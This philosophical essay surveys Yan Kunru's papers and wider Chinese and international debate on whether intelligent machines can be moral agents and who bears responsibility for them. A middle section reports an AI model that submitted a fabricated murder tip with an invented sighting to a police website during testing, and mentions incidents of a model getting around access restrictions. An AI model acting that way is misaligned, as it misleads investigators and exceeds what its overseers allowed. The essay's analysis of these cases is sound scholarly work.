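# Yan Kunru on whether intelligent machines can be moral agents

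## Yan Kunru's papers and the question they ask

Yan Kunru (闫坤如, born 1977) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes about the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. When she published her 2018 and 2019 papers on the subject, she was a professor at the School of Marxism of South China University of Technology in Guangzhou. By 2024 she was at the School of Philosophy and Social Development of South China Normal University, also in Guangzhou. The journals list three grants from the National Social Science Fund of China for this work (17ZDA028, 18BZX047 and 21&ZD063) and one university research grant (ZDPY10).

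Her papers bear on whether an intelligent machine can be a moral agent, a being that does right or wrong and can answer for it. Philosophers in many countries have taken up this question. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. If a person had been steering, people would ask what the driver saw and whether there was time to brake, and they might blame the driver. If a branch had fallen on the pedestrian, nobody would blame the branch. The car picks its own manoeuvres, as a driver does, but a company built it and an owner sent it out on the road. Whether it makes sense to blame the car, or only the people who made and used it, depends on what kind of thing the car is and on what blame is for.

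In China the question gained official backing in July 2017, when the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划) listed ethical norms among the "safeguard measures" for the national AI strategy. Papers on AI ethics multiplied after that, as Hou Naizhen (2022) reports in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), a Japanese-language survey of work from July 2017 to January 2021. Official bodies later published their own principles. In June 2019 a national expert committee issued eight principles for AI governance, including shared responsibility.

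### The papers

Four of Yan's papers deal with machine moral agency, though the two from 2024 do so only indirectly. Yan and a co-author submitted the earliest in January 2018, six months after the plan came out.

- Yan and Ma (2018), *人工智能伦理问题及其规约之径* ("Ethical problems of artificial intelligence and ways to regulate them"), in 东北大学学报(社会科学版), the social science journal of Northeastern University in Shenyang. The co-author is Ma Shaoqing (马少卿), of the same School of Marxism. The question is what ethical problems AI may cause, conflicts over responsibility included, and whose conduct society should regulate in response.
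- Yan (2019), *机器人伦理学:机器的伦理学还是人的伦理学?* ("Robot ethics: an ethics of machines or an ethics of people?"), in the same journal. The question is whether robot ethics concerns the conduct of machines or the conduct of the people who design and handle them.
- Yan (2024), *人工智能体价值对齐的分布式路径探赜* ("Exploring distributed paths to value alignment for artificial agents"), in 上海师范大学学报(哲学社会科学版), Shanghai Normal University's journal of philosophy and social sciences. The question is how to keep AI agents from departing from human values, and what limits to place on their design.
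- A further paper from 2024, *人工智能价值对齐的价值表征及伦理路径* ("Value representation and ethical paths in AI value alignment"), in 伦理学研究 (*Studies in Ethics*). To judge by the title, the question is how to represent human values for an AI system and by what ethical route to align the system with them.

This account of Yan's views is based on the abstracts of the first three papers and only the title of the fourth. The abstracts state her conclusions but omit most of her reasoning, so any fuller argument on her behalf is a reconstruction.

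Neither Northeastern abstract mentions Marx, though readers outside China may expect a specifically Marxist treatment from someone at a School of Marxism. Yan's points of reference in both are largely international. The keywords that she and Ma chose include the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that came out of a 2017 conference in California, and Yan's 2019 abstract starts from a distinction she credits to foreign scholars.

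Of the three papers, the 2019 one comes closest to the question of machine moral agency. It is the only one with 道德主体, which the journal translates as "moral agent", among its keywords. The keywords of her 2024 paper are artificial agents, value alignment (bringing an AI system's conduct into line with human values), limited rationality and autonomy. Autonomy also matters to the question of moral agency, since many philosophers think a moral agent must have it, but the 2024 paper is mainly about design. Hou's survey does not discuss Yan, and Hou does not claim it is complete, so it is no help in judging how other Chinese philosophers received her work.

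### Agents, patients and responsible subjects

Three ideas run close together in this debate, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. An ordinary adult is the standard example. An adult who promises to collect a friend's child from school but goes to the cinema instead has done something wrong, and the friend can fairly demand an explanation.

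A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral consideration, whether or not it is a moral agent. The word "patient" here comes from the old contrast between acting and undergoing. An infant does no wrong by screaming at night, but it is a moral patient because an adult who leaves it unfed wrongs it. Most adults are both agents and patients, so the difference rarely shows in daily life.

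Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent debates on the moral status of robots"), describes how philosophers first approached the moral status of robots through agency, asking whether and how people could hold the robot itself responsible. Some later reversed the question and asked whether people owe robots consideration, which is the debate about "robot rights". The two questions can have different answers. A machine that felt pain but had no grasp of right and wrong would, like an infant, be owed consideration without being responsible for its conduct. It is harder to say whether a machine could be responsible for its conduct and be owed nothing.

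A responsible subject (责任主体) is the party that bears responsibility for an action or its outcome. For example, if a company's factory leaks solvent into a river, the company owes the cost of the clean-up even after the manager who neglected the valve has resigned. Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that people generally think of companies as moral agents as well. Courtenage then asks whether intelligent machines could be moral agents too, given that a company is not a human being either. The comparison is useful but limited, because a company acts through people who can deliberate, apologise and change its policy, and there may be no such people involved in a machine's decision to swerve left.

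Someone can also be responsible for an act they did not perform. When a toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, the parents are the responsible subject and pay for it. Similarly, the people who made or use a robot can be responsible for what it does. This is roughly how Yan understands robot ethics, which she defines as taking human beings as the responsible subject.

### What 道德主体 can mean

The three ideas are easier to confuse in Chinese because the usual vocabulary relies so heavily on one word, 主体, the philosophical term for a subject as opposed to an object. 道德 means "moral" or "morality", so 道德主体 is literally "moral subject", and many authors use it where an English-speaking philosopher would write "moral agent". Hou reports a 2020 paper in which Han Min and Zhao Haiming apply the contrast between subject and object to a strong AI that has passed the singularity (the point at which machine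 intelligence surpasses human intelligence). They expect that people would then face it as one subject faces another, and no longer as a subject faces an object.

In a footnote on the phrase "artificial moral agent", Hou points out that Chinese has two translations of "moral agent": 道德行为者, literally a moral doer or actor, and 道德主体. Hou's examples of 道德主体 are a 2020 paper by Dai Yibin and the 2018 Chinese version of JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian Robotic Ethics". Yan also uses 主体 for "agent". The journal translates the keyword 道德主体 as "moral agent", and the English abstract translates 责任主体 as "responsibility agent".

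The claim that human beings are the 责任主体 for robots does not imply that robots are not 道德主体, although the shared word 主体 makes that inference tempting. A delivery driver who carelessly scrapes a parked car is a moral agent if anyone is, even where the employer pays for the damage. To show that a robot cannot be a moral agent, a philosopher has to say what a moral agent needs and then show that the robot lacks it.

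Agents and patients can also get mixed up, above all in translation. An English reader may take "moral subject" (道德主体) to mean a being whose interests count morally, which is a moral patient. On that reading, Dai's 2020 paper would both deny and grant robots the same status. As Hou summarises it, Dai argues that robots cannot be 道德主体, because they cannot have mental states, but might still come to qualify as moral patients. The argument adapts the ideas of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another person's face. Dai treats the robot as a "quasi-other" that depends on us, and limits the claim about moral patients to two sorts of case. In one, a robot that has learned language actively engages with people, as a care robot might with an elderly person. In the other, people have formed a meaningful relationship with the robot.

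Some authors choose words that prevent the mix-up. Dai's title pairs 道德主体 with 道德接受者, a moral recipient. Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern"), drops 主体 and contrasts 道德行为体, an entity that acts morally, with 道德承受体, an entity that receives such action. Yang credits environmental ethics with drawing the distinction and with extending the class of moral patients beyond human beings. In Yang's account, robot ethics has since expanded both classes, so that patients now include robots, which are artefacts, and agents include social robots with moral functions. Being a "moral agent" in this last sense evidently requires less than it does in Dai's paper.

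The largest source of confusion is probably what conditions something must meet to be called a 道德主体 (moral subject). Calling something a subject suggests that it has an inner point of view, and Hou discusses the Chinese literature on this question under the heading of subjectivity (主体性). Duan Weiwen argued in 2017 that the apparent subjectivity of AI only imitates the function of real subjectivity, without will or self-awareness, and that such systems should be called pseudo-subjects. Liu Yong'an (2021) denies that present AI is a moral subject because it has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience. Wu Tongli (2020) would recognise an AI as a moral subject if it can judge a situation independently and reach decisions by adjusting the rules it works with. Liu and Wu could agree on every detail of a robot's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is a 道德主体, because they set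 different conditions for the term.

The English word "agent" can cause confusion here. Engineers use it for a program that pursues a task with some independence, so "moral agent" can sound like a well-behaved kind of software agent. Chinese uses different words for the two. The artificial agents in the title of Yan's 2024 paper are 人工智能体, where 智能体 means something like "intelligent entity". The term does not contain 主体 ("subject"), so in using it Yan has not conceded that artificial agents are moral subjects.

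| Chinese term | Literal sense | English counterpart | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 道德主体 | moral subject | moral agent | keywords of Yan's 2019 paper; Dai, as Hou reports |
| 道德行为者 | moral doer | moral agent | the alternative that Hou records |
| 道德行为体 | morally acting entity | moral agent | Yang |
| 道德接受者 | moral recipient | moral patient | Dai's title, in Hou's references |
| 道德承受体 | entity on the receiving end | moral patient | Yang |
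| 责任主体 | subject of responsibility | responsible subject | abstract of Yan's 2019 paper |

The English translation still varies. A 2026 paper, *人工智能体能否成为道德主体*, has the English title "Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject", with "subject" where Yan's journal printed "agent". "Subject" suits the paper's openly Marxist argument that moral subjecthood grows out of the material work through which human beings change the world and form themselves. On this view, AI is a tool outside those social relations, and granting it the status of a moral subject would be a mistake about what it is and would encourage people to hand over their own moral judgement. With "moral agent" in the title, readers might expect a narrower discussion of whether machines can make moral decisions.

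Yan's 2019 abstract lists 道德主体 as a keyword but never uses it in a sentence. When she contrasts robot ethics with machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines should behave towards people, she uses 责任主体. The abstract is therefore clear about who bears responsibility in robot ethics, but much less clear about whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

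## Robot ethics, machine ethics and human responsibility

In her 2019 paper, Yan starts from the view of foreign scholars that robot ethics and machine ethics are related but have different subject matter. Robot ethics is about how people should design, handle and treat robots, while machine ethics is about how machines can behave ethically towards people.

For a robot that carries medicines around a hospital at night, robot ethics deals with questions such as whether the hospital may let it film patients and whether nurses should be able to switch it off. Machine ethics deals with what the robot should do when it meets a patient who has fallen in the corridor while another patient upstairs is waiting for insulin.

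Yan then says that the responsible subject is the machine in machine ethics and human beings in robot ethics. She concludes that robot ethics, as an ethics of human responsibility, can bring about the ethical development of robots only by analysing people's ethical stance towards robots, the research approaches open to the field, and its institutional safeguards.

The abstract lists these three without explaining them, so what follows is a reconstruction. The ethical stance probably concerns whether people regard a robot as equipment, as a companion or as something they can mistreat. A research approach might start from general principles or from particular uses, such as robots in care homes. Institutional safeguards would include the laws, standards and inspections that hold people to their duties when good intentions fail.

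### What the distinction settles

Not everyone uses the term "robot ethics" as Yan does. Okamoto Shinpei drew a similar line in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* (2013) ("Two kinds of ethics concerning robot development"), though nothing indicates that Yan had this paper in mind. Okamoto separates work on the social impact of robots such as autonomous weapons and sex robots from work on how a robot could become a moral agent, but uses "robot ethics" for both. Yang also counts social robots among the moral agents that robot ethics recognises. So when Yan makes people the responsible subject of robot ethics, she is partly choosing how to use the term.

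A definition of this kind cannot show that machines are incapable of responsibility, just as a handbook of ethics for teachers does not show that pupils cannot act wrongly. The other half of the distinction, if anything, suggests the opposite. If machine ethics really takes machines as the responsible subject, then either some machines can be responsible or the field is about something that does not exist. On a weaker reading, machine ethics only sets standards for how machines behave. A lift can meet a safety standard by reopening its doors when a hand is trapped, though nobody thinks the lift is responsible for doing so. Yan's wording fits the stronger reading better, but she may only be reporting how foreign scholars describe the field.

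Some later work in the same journal supports the weaker reading. In *从"合乎道德设计"走向"出于道德设计"* (2025) ("From design that accords with morality to design that proceeds from morality"), Wang Zijun and Chen Duowen treat moral design as a core topic of machine ethics and distinguish two kinds. Designers can embed human moral principles in an AI system, in which case the resulting morality still belongs to human beings, or they can embed a moral foundation from which the AI develops its own morality. Wang and Chen prefer the second approach but expect the two to complement each other in preventing immoral behaviour. An engineer who takes the first approach can do machine ethics without supposing that the machine is responsible for anything.

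The distinction does establish a more modest point, that questions about what people owe one another when they build and use robots remain whether or not machines can be moral agents. Even if the hospital robot could be to blame for running into a nurse, we would still need to know whether the manufacturer had tested the brakes. Blaming the robot would not necessarily reduce the manufacturer's blame, just as the guilt of someone who talks a friend into a burglary is not halved because the friend is guilty too.

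### Duties for designers, users and the law

The 2018 paper is more specific about what human responsibility involves in practice. Yan and Ma expect AI to bring conflicts over ethical responsibility and to spread risk through society. They also mention a wider gap between rich and poor and damage to the environment. They propose regulating the conduct of the people who design and use intelligent machines, promoting professional ethics among those who work in AI, and improving the law. They argue that society can keep the use of such machines safe and protect fundamental human interests only if it takes these steps.

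Every one of these measures is addressed to people. With a robot that lifts patients in a care home, for instance, the designer would limit the force of its arms and the home would train its staff. An engineer with a sense of professional duty would refuse to approve a faulty sensor, and the law would settle who compensates an injured resident. (The example is not Yan and Ma's.)

The Asilomar AI Principles, which Yan and Ma list as a keyword, fit this approach. Under one principle, the designers and builders of advanced AI are responsible for shaping the moral consequences of its use and misuse. Under another, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Yan and Ma do not say in their abstract which principles they rely on.

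Designers and users will sometimes disagree about who is at fault for an accident. Duan Weiwen, whose 2017 paper Hou summarises, proposes separating responsibility for controlling an artificial agent from responsibility for designing it. The fault is one of control if the care home overrides the robot's force limit, and one of design if the limit was too high when the robot left the factory. Yan and Ma name both designers and users but, at least in their abstract, give no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

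Their measures are also mostly ways for people to prevent harm. The hardest objection to an ethics of human responsibility concerns what happens after a machine has caused harm even though people did more or less what they should.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. Peng Cheng and Zhihui Zhang take it as their starting point in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies. One can set the argument out like this:

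1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Machines that learn, or that choose their own course of action, sometimes cause harm that no designer, owner or user could have foreseen or prevented.
3. In those cases, no person is to blame.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because it lacks the kind of mind that blame requires.
5. So there are harms that look like wrongs and for which nobody is to blame.

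For Yan, the problem is the third step. In robot ethics, we look for a responsible human being, and here there would be none. Someone who believes machines can be moral agents can avoid the conclusion by denying the fourth step, but to keep responsibility with people, one has to dispute the first or second step or accept the conclusion.

The first two steps are weaker together than they look, because "foreseen" can refer to a particular harm or to a kind of harm. A man who lets a badly trained dog loose in a park cannot foresee which child it will bite, but he can foresee that it may bite someone, and that is enough to blame him. Similarly, a company may be unable to predict what its machine will do on a particular day but still know that it sometimes does things nobody asked for. The second step is plausible for particular harms, but the first is true only if foreseeing the kind of harm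 is enough. There would be a real gap only if nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm. There may be such cases, though probably far fewer than the argument implies.

Cheng and Zhang also describe what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Engineers, managers, software modules and the surroundings may all contribute to one accident, so it is hard to say whose contribution counts. This differs from the responsibility gap because there are too many candidates for responsibility rather than none. Better records can help. In an essay published by Caixin (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recommends impact assessments, audits and an AI ombudsman, partly so that investigators can trace harms to legal persons who can be held to account.

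Cheng and Zhang think blaming the machine would make matters worse. They cite an experiment in which people whose interaction with a robot had failed tended to blame the robot, because they credited it with a human-like mind. If that becomes a habit, the institutions behind the robot face fewer demands to explain themselves. The openly Marxist *人工智能体能否成为道德主体* (2026) contains a similar warning, that treating responsibility as something a machine has would hide the real structures of social power.

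These are good reasons to be suspicious when a company blames its algorithm, but they do not show that a machine could never be responsible. A machine might be responsible even if the company also finds it convenient to blame. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi argue more directly in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (2025) ("An ontological analysis of whether generative AI qualifies as a subject") that only human beings bear moral and legal responsibility, drawing on what earlier thinkers meant by "subject" and "person". But they argue from what they call the baseline of humanism, which a defender of machine agency would presumably dispute.

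### The extended subject

*试论人工智能的伦理责任* ("On the ethical responsibility of artificial intelligence"), a 2020 paper from Shanghai University's philosophy department, offers a way to close the responsibility gap without choosing between people and machines. It rejects both "new instrumentalism", which treats intelligent machines as the slaves of human beings, and the tendency among supporters of machine ethics to make them moral subjects. According to the paper, both positions run into many difficulties over responsibility. Its hybrid alternative considers people and machines as a whole and extends the moral subject to include other people and non-human entities. Responsibility for what a machine does then falls on all the responsible parties connected with it.

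Suppose, for example, that a surgeon operates through a robotic arm and the operation goes wrong. One can ask whether the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer foresaw the error, but perhaps none did. On the hybrid view, as reconstructed here, one asks instead which parties made up the whole that performed the operation, a question that nearly always has an answer.

A drawback of joint responsibility is that a patient who hears that the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer and machine all share it still does not know who will apologise, pay, or redesign the robotic arm. The arm cannot do any of these things, so a person would have to do them on its behalf.

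So someone who keeps responsibility with people can accept most of the proposal. They could reply that responsibility should be shared among everyone who designed, sold, approved and used the machine, but not with the machine itself. Yan does not give this reply in her abstracts. The machine helped to cause the harm, as a worn cable helps to cause a lift accident, but helping to cause harm does not make something answerable for it. Responsibility also need not involve blame, since a manufacturer that profits from a risky product can owe compensation and an explanation even when it was not careless. The fifth step of the gap argument would then be true of a few cases, and somebody would still have to put things right in those cases.

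Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能* (2026) ("How an ethics of responsibility for AI is possible on the basis of moral mediation"), would think this reply leaves too much out. They follow the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technology shapes what people notice and do. In one of their examples, long-term users of driver-assistance systems become less alert, and a name like "Autopilot" encourages them to overestimate the system. After a crash, the developer can point out that the driver had a duty to supervise. Calling the system a mere tool hides how much it contributed to the crash. Luo and Li conclude that responsibility arises across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social conditions.

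Luo and Li are right that calling AI a tool can protect its developer. But the remedy they propose consists of tasks for human beings. Designers should assess how a system will influence its users, users should stay critical and report faults, and governments should legislate and audit. Engineers would also have to meet the technical requirements, such as transparency and a means of human intervention. For present-day systems, this advice is close to Yan and Ma's. The two pairs disagree mainly about the future, when Luo and Li expect human beings and more advanced AI to share responsibility.

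### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent incident allows a comparison of these views. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

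Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. In the tip, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it.

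Yan has not written about this case, and her paper on robot ethics came out seven years earlier, so this paragraph applies her distinction to it. On the robot ethics view, the people at Anthropic are responsible for the tip. The company was both designer and user, so the usual argument between the two over responsibility does not arise. Its staff chose to run the test on live websites and wrote instructions that left a gap. Yan and Ma's call for professional ethics would also apply to the delay, which the police called "unacceptable".

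Perhaps no single employee did anything very bad. One person could have drafted the instructions, another approved the test, and a third assumed that somebody was reading the logs. This is the problem of many hands, and the usual answer is to hold the company responsible. Courtenage observes that people generally treat companies as moral agents, which fits what happened. In their statement, the police referred to what technology companies must do to keep their systems from sending false information, and Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

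The case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Probably nobody at Anthropic foresaw that particular tip. But the list of forbidden actions shows that staff had thought about unwanted behaviour on real websites, and a random selection of webpages will include some with forms. The 72 days were a failure of monitoring, and the model's unpredictability does not excuse that failure.

Other incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) come closer to a responsibility gap, since in some of them Claude got around a restriction that someone had put in place and reached data behind a fee or an access token. But now that Anthropic has published the report, it could hardly call another such incident unforeseeable.

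On the extended-subject view, responsibility would fall on the company, its staff and perhaps Claude, but it is less clear who else would be responsible. The English abstract of the Shanghai paper assigns responsibility to "all agents related to intelligent machines". That would include the police, who were related to this machine because they ran an anonymous form that anyone could fill in, though hardly anyone would blame them for that. The Chinese abstract uses the narrower phrase "responsible parties", but this excludes the police only if we already know who is responsible.

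In machine ethics, as Yan uses the term, the question is about Claude itself. By any ordinary standard it should not have sent the tip, because inventing a witness in a murder case is wrong. It is harder to decide whether Claude did wrong or only produced something that would have been wrong coming from a person. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this reading. A person filling in the form would have known that real detectives might read it. To blame Claude in the same way, one would have to show that it also understood this, and that it meant what it wrote as a claim about a real murder.

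## Intentionality and free will as conditions of moral agency

Intentionality is the property of being about something, which beliefs, intentions and other mental states have. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and an intention to post a letter is about the letter. Whether Claude meant its false tip as a claim about a real murder is a question about intentionality. Philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents often say that machines lack intentionality, free will, or both. Yan's 2019 abstract mentions neither condition, so the argument below belongs to the wider debate around her papers and may not be hers.

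1. A moral agent must act from intentions of its own.
2. A moral agent must be able to choose otherwise.
3. Machines do not act from intentions of their own and cannot choose otherwise.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

These conditions are familiar. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) describes a "standard concept" of moral agency that requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. It also describes James Moor's ranking of ethical agents, in which only human beings so far count as "full" ones, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality.

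The third premise is stronger than it needs to be. If a moral agent must meet both conditions, a machine that fails either one is not a moral agent. An opponent of machine agency therefore needs to show only that machines lack intentions or that they lack freedom, while a defender has to show that they have both, or that one of the conditions is unnecessary.

A thermostat would be too easy a test. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline over a long period and responds flexibly to threats, including kinds that nobody defined in advance. Suppose its makers gave it the goal of keeping smugglers from landing but left the means open. The drone discovers that small boats turn back when it flies low across their bows. One night a dinghy swerves to avoid it and capsizes. (The smugglers and the dinghy are not List's.)

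### Intentions of its own

The drone might have no intentions, or only its makers' intentions. Duan Weiwen, who calls AI a "pseudo-subject", would presumably say it has none, since in Hou's summary Duan thinks AI behaves like a person only because its designers make it. Dai Yibin, who accepts that robots may become moral patients but not that they have mental states, would have to say the same.

Duan is right that designers build AI to imitate people, but some imitations are also the real thing. An artificial heart really does pump blood, while a computer model of a storm produces no actual rain. To show that AI has no intentions, Duan would need to show that imitated intentions are more like the simulated rain than like the artificial heart's pumping.

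List in effect treats them as more like the pumping. He takes a belief to be a representation of how things are, and a desire to be a representation of a state to bring about. On these definitions, the drone believes that there is a dinghy off the beach and desires that the dinghy not land. One might object that language models, at least, give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List replies by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations would help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models that held up across different prompts.

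List argues that a correct description at one level does not make a description at a higher level false. Political scientists explain votes by what people want, even though voters' behavior can also be described in terms of neurons. List's argument seems right, and it makes it hard to deny that the drone has intentions merely because it runs on code.

The second answer, that the intentions belong to the makers, looks more promising. List discusses a related objection by Sven Nyholm, who thinks we should see such machines as partners in a collaboration that human beings start, supervise and manage. The makers did choose the goal, but that can't be enough to disqualify the drone. A soldier whose officer orders him to keep smugglers off the same beach also gets his goal from someone else, and if he swamps a dinghy to do it, the swamping is still his act.

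The soldier can also consider the order and refuse it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which is mainly about moral patients, describes a reflective agent as one that can endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and a rational agent as one that can also assess them by reason. On this reading, the low pass is the drone's own idea, but the goal is not its own in the sense that matters, because the drone cannot consider whether an empty beach is worth a drowning. It would then resemble the infants and complex animals in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which have intentions without being moral agents. The same work attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that every moral agent must be an intentional system, though an intentional system need not be a moral agent.

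In *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The moral prospects between humans and AI agents"), Tian Haiping (2025) also identifies the inability to reflect as the obstacle. Tian speaks of a "machine intentionality", comparing it to a bat's, but holds that AI agents lack subjectivity and so remain the tools they started as. In Tian's view, they cannot achieve reflexivity, which is awareness directed at itself, or feel the unease it brings, so the drone may change its flight path after the capsizing without being troubled by what happened.

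Tian's condition seems too strong in requiring unease, since someone who turns down a bribe without worrying is still a moral agent. Without the unease, the condition requires only the ability to question one's own aims. The drone lacks this ability, but it is harder to see why every machine must lack it. Tian also finds a "new slavery setup" hidden in the arrangement, presumably with the machines as slaves, which is surprising if they are tools.

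The openly Marxist *人工智能体能否成为道德主体* (2026) gives a different reason for denying that machines have purposes of their own. It holds that the material work that makes people moral subjects also gives them the capacity to form intentions and choose between values. A fisherman on the drone's stretch of coast makes his living there, and his purposes grow out of that work, whereas the drone needs nothing from the beach. Human beings may well have acquired their purposes this way, but a further argument is needed to show that there is no other way to acquire them.

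### Whether intentions must be felt

Liu Yong'an (2021) argues that whether an artificial moral agent is possible depends on phenomenal consciousness. In Hou's account of the argument, AI has no physical basis for felt experience because it is not a biological organism. Its seemingly mental behaviour is only functional, and people can observe it only from outside. It also lacks a first-person view of itself, as well as the empathy and emotion that Liu thinks moral awareness requires.

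We observe other people's minds only from outside too, so the point about observation does not distinguish machines from people. The biological point would, but it would also exclude every future computer, whereas Liu, at least in Hou's summary, concludes only that AI is not yet a moral subject.

Liu's appeal to emotion is more persuasive. A being that had never been frightened might know that capsizing frightens people only as a fact, the way most of us know the boiling point of lead, without being moved by it. Fu Changzhen (2019), whom Hou also discusses, similarly bases the human sense of responsibility on empathy and thinks robots can at most react to emotions without having natural ones. But a paramedic on the ninth call of the night may feel very little and still treat the patient well, and we would hold the paramedic responsible for a careless mistake. A moral agent plainly doesn't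 need to feel something on each occasion, but it is less clear whether someone who had never felt anything could understand what was at stake.

Some philosophers approach this through the "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being physically and functionally identical to a human but without felt experience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) uses the idea to argue that moral reasoning, intentionality and reflection do not logically require consciousness. If these capacities best explain an AI system's sustained moral behaviour, people may credit the system with an ethics of its own. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) likewise suggests that a future AI that deliberated and evaluated itself as humans do might deserve a similar degree of moral agency, even without conscious experience.

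As *Meta-ethics and AI* also notes, opponents can reply that responsibility depends on experience and that a zombie would not count as a moral subject. The thought experiment cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether a zombie would be to blame for sinking a dinghy. But it suggests that Liu is adding a condition to the argument. If consciousness matters to blame, it probably matters for its own sake, and someone who relies on it should say so instead of building it into the word "intention".

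### Choosing otherwise

Several Chinese authors argue that machines lack free will because they lack awareness. Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui (2019) wrote in a Confucian debate over whether the traditional distinction between human beings and beasts also separates people from robots. In Hou's summary, they argue that robots have no self-awareness and therefore no free will, and that morality rests on the autonomy of free will. The legal scholar Ye Liangfang, in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗?* ("Is artificial intelligence a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), argues that AI cannot have free will because consciousness can neither arise within it nor enter it from outside. Ye adds that AI could not feel the pains of punishment, which would be a reason not to punish the drone even if it had free will.

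*人工智能体能否成为道德主体* also appeals to determinism, on the grounds that algorithms and data fix what an AI system does. With exactly the same code, memory and sensor readings, the drone would presumably make the same low pass every time. But if choosing otherwise means acting differently with every physical detail unchanged, people may never do it either, because brains may obey physical laws that leave only one outcome. A random number generator would let the drone act differently, but nobody would think that made it more responsible.

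So the second premise needs a weaker sense of "able", and most philosophers think there is one. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that free will is consistent with determinism. Some compatibilists drop the requirement of alternatives. List keeps it but places the alternatives at the level where we describe beliefs, goals and choices.

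A description of what the drone perceives and wants, such as "dinghy ahead, goal is to keep it off the beach", fits many different complete physical states of the drone, including its memory. Each physical state leads to only one action, but some of the states that fit the description may lead to a low pass and others to a wide circle. Both actions are then possible given what the drone perceives and wants. In List's terms, the drone can be indeterministic at the level of agency while the underlying physical processes are deterministic.

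This kind of openness is not enough for free will. A roulette wheel can land on red or black if all we know is that somebody has spun it, yet it has no free will. List avoids that result by requiring intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control together. An agent has causal control when its intentional states make the difference to what it does. This means that it would not have performed the action without the intention, and that it would still have performed it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The roulette wheel has no intentions, so it cannot have causal control, but the drone could. To test this, engineers could remove the drone's aim of turning the boat back and see whether the low pass disappeared, then restore the aim in a slightly different wind and see whether the low pass returned.

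Wu Tongli (2020) sets a roughly similar standard. Wu objects to what Hou translates as "ideal rule-ism", the hope that good enough rules, strictly followed, will keep robots out of moral danger. Wu thinks this hope rests on the assumption that only people are moral subjects. In Wu's view, an AI that judges situations and adjusts its rules is a moral subject and has real autonomy, even if that autonomy differs from the human kind.

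The drone seems to meet that standard, since it assessed the boats and found a new way of dealing with them. But it adjusted its methods only to serve its goal. A burglar who learns which windows are easiest to force also adapts his rules to circumstances, but he is a moral agent because he could see a reason not to break in at all. Wu's condition may therefore be enough for autonomy in flying the drone but not for moral agency.

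Choosing otherwise includes choosing not to act. Wang Shuqing (2020) compares artificial agents that deliberately refrain from acting with people who do the same, in *人工智能体"有意不为"的伦理意蕴* ("Ethical implications of artificial agents' 'intending not to do'"), published in the same journal as Yan's 2018 and 2019 papers. Suppose the drone calculates that a low pass would turn the dinghy back but decides against it because of the swell. It has refrained from making the pass, whereas a drone with a flat battery has only failed to make it. If that difference helps to explain what the drone does, it is hard to maintain that the drone never has options.

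### Explanation and blame

To judge whether a machine meets his conditions, List proposes asking whether treating it as an agent that chooses explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A chess computer fails this test because a rule that takes each position to the next move explains its play just as well. A thermostat also fails. Human beings pass, and so would an AI system too complex to explain in practice without mentioning goals and choices. Investigators of the capsizing would learn more from hearing that the drone had found low passes effective than from a printout of its logic operations.

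List aims to set out criteria and leaves open whether any current system meets them. In a later version of the paper, List mentions Martela (2025), who argues that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will".

All this counts heavily against the claim that machines cannot choose otherwise. But we also explain a cat's jump onto the table by saying it wanted the fish, and we do not think the cat did wrong. List agrees that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. A responsible agent also needs moral cognition, which animals arguably lack. So List's argument, if it succeeds, removes one objection to machine agency but does not by itself show that any machine is a moral agent.

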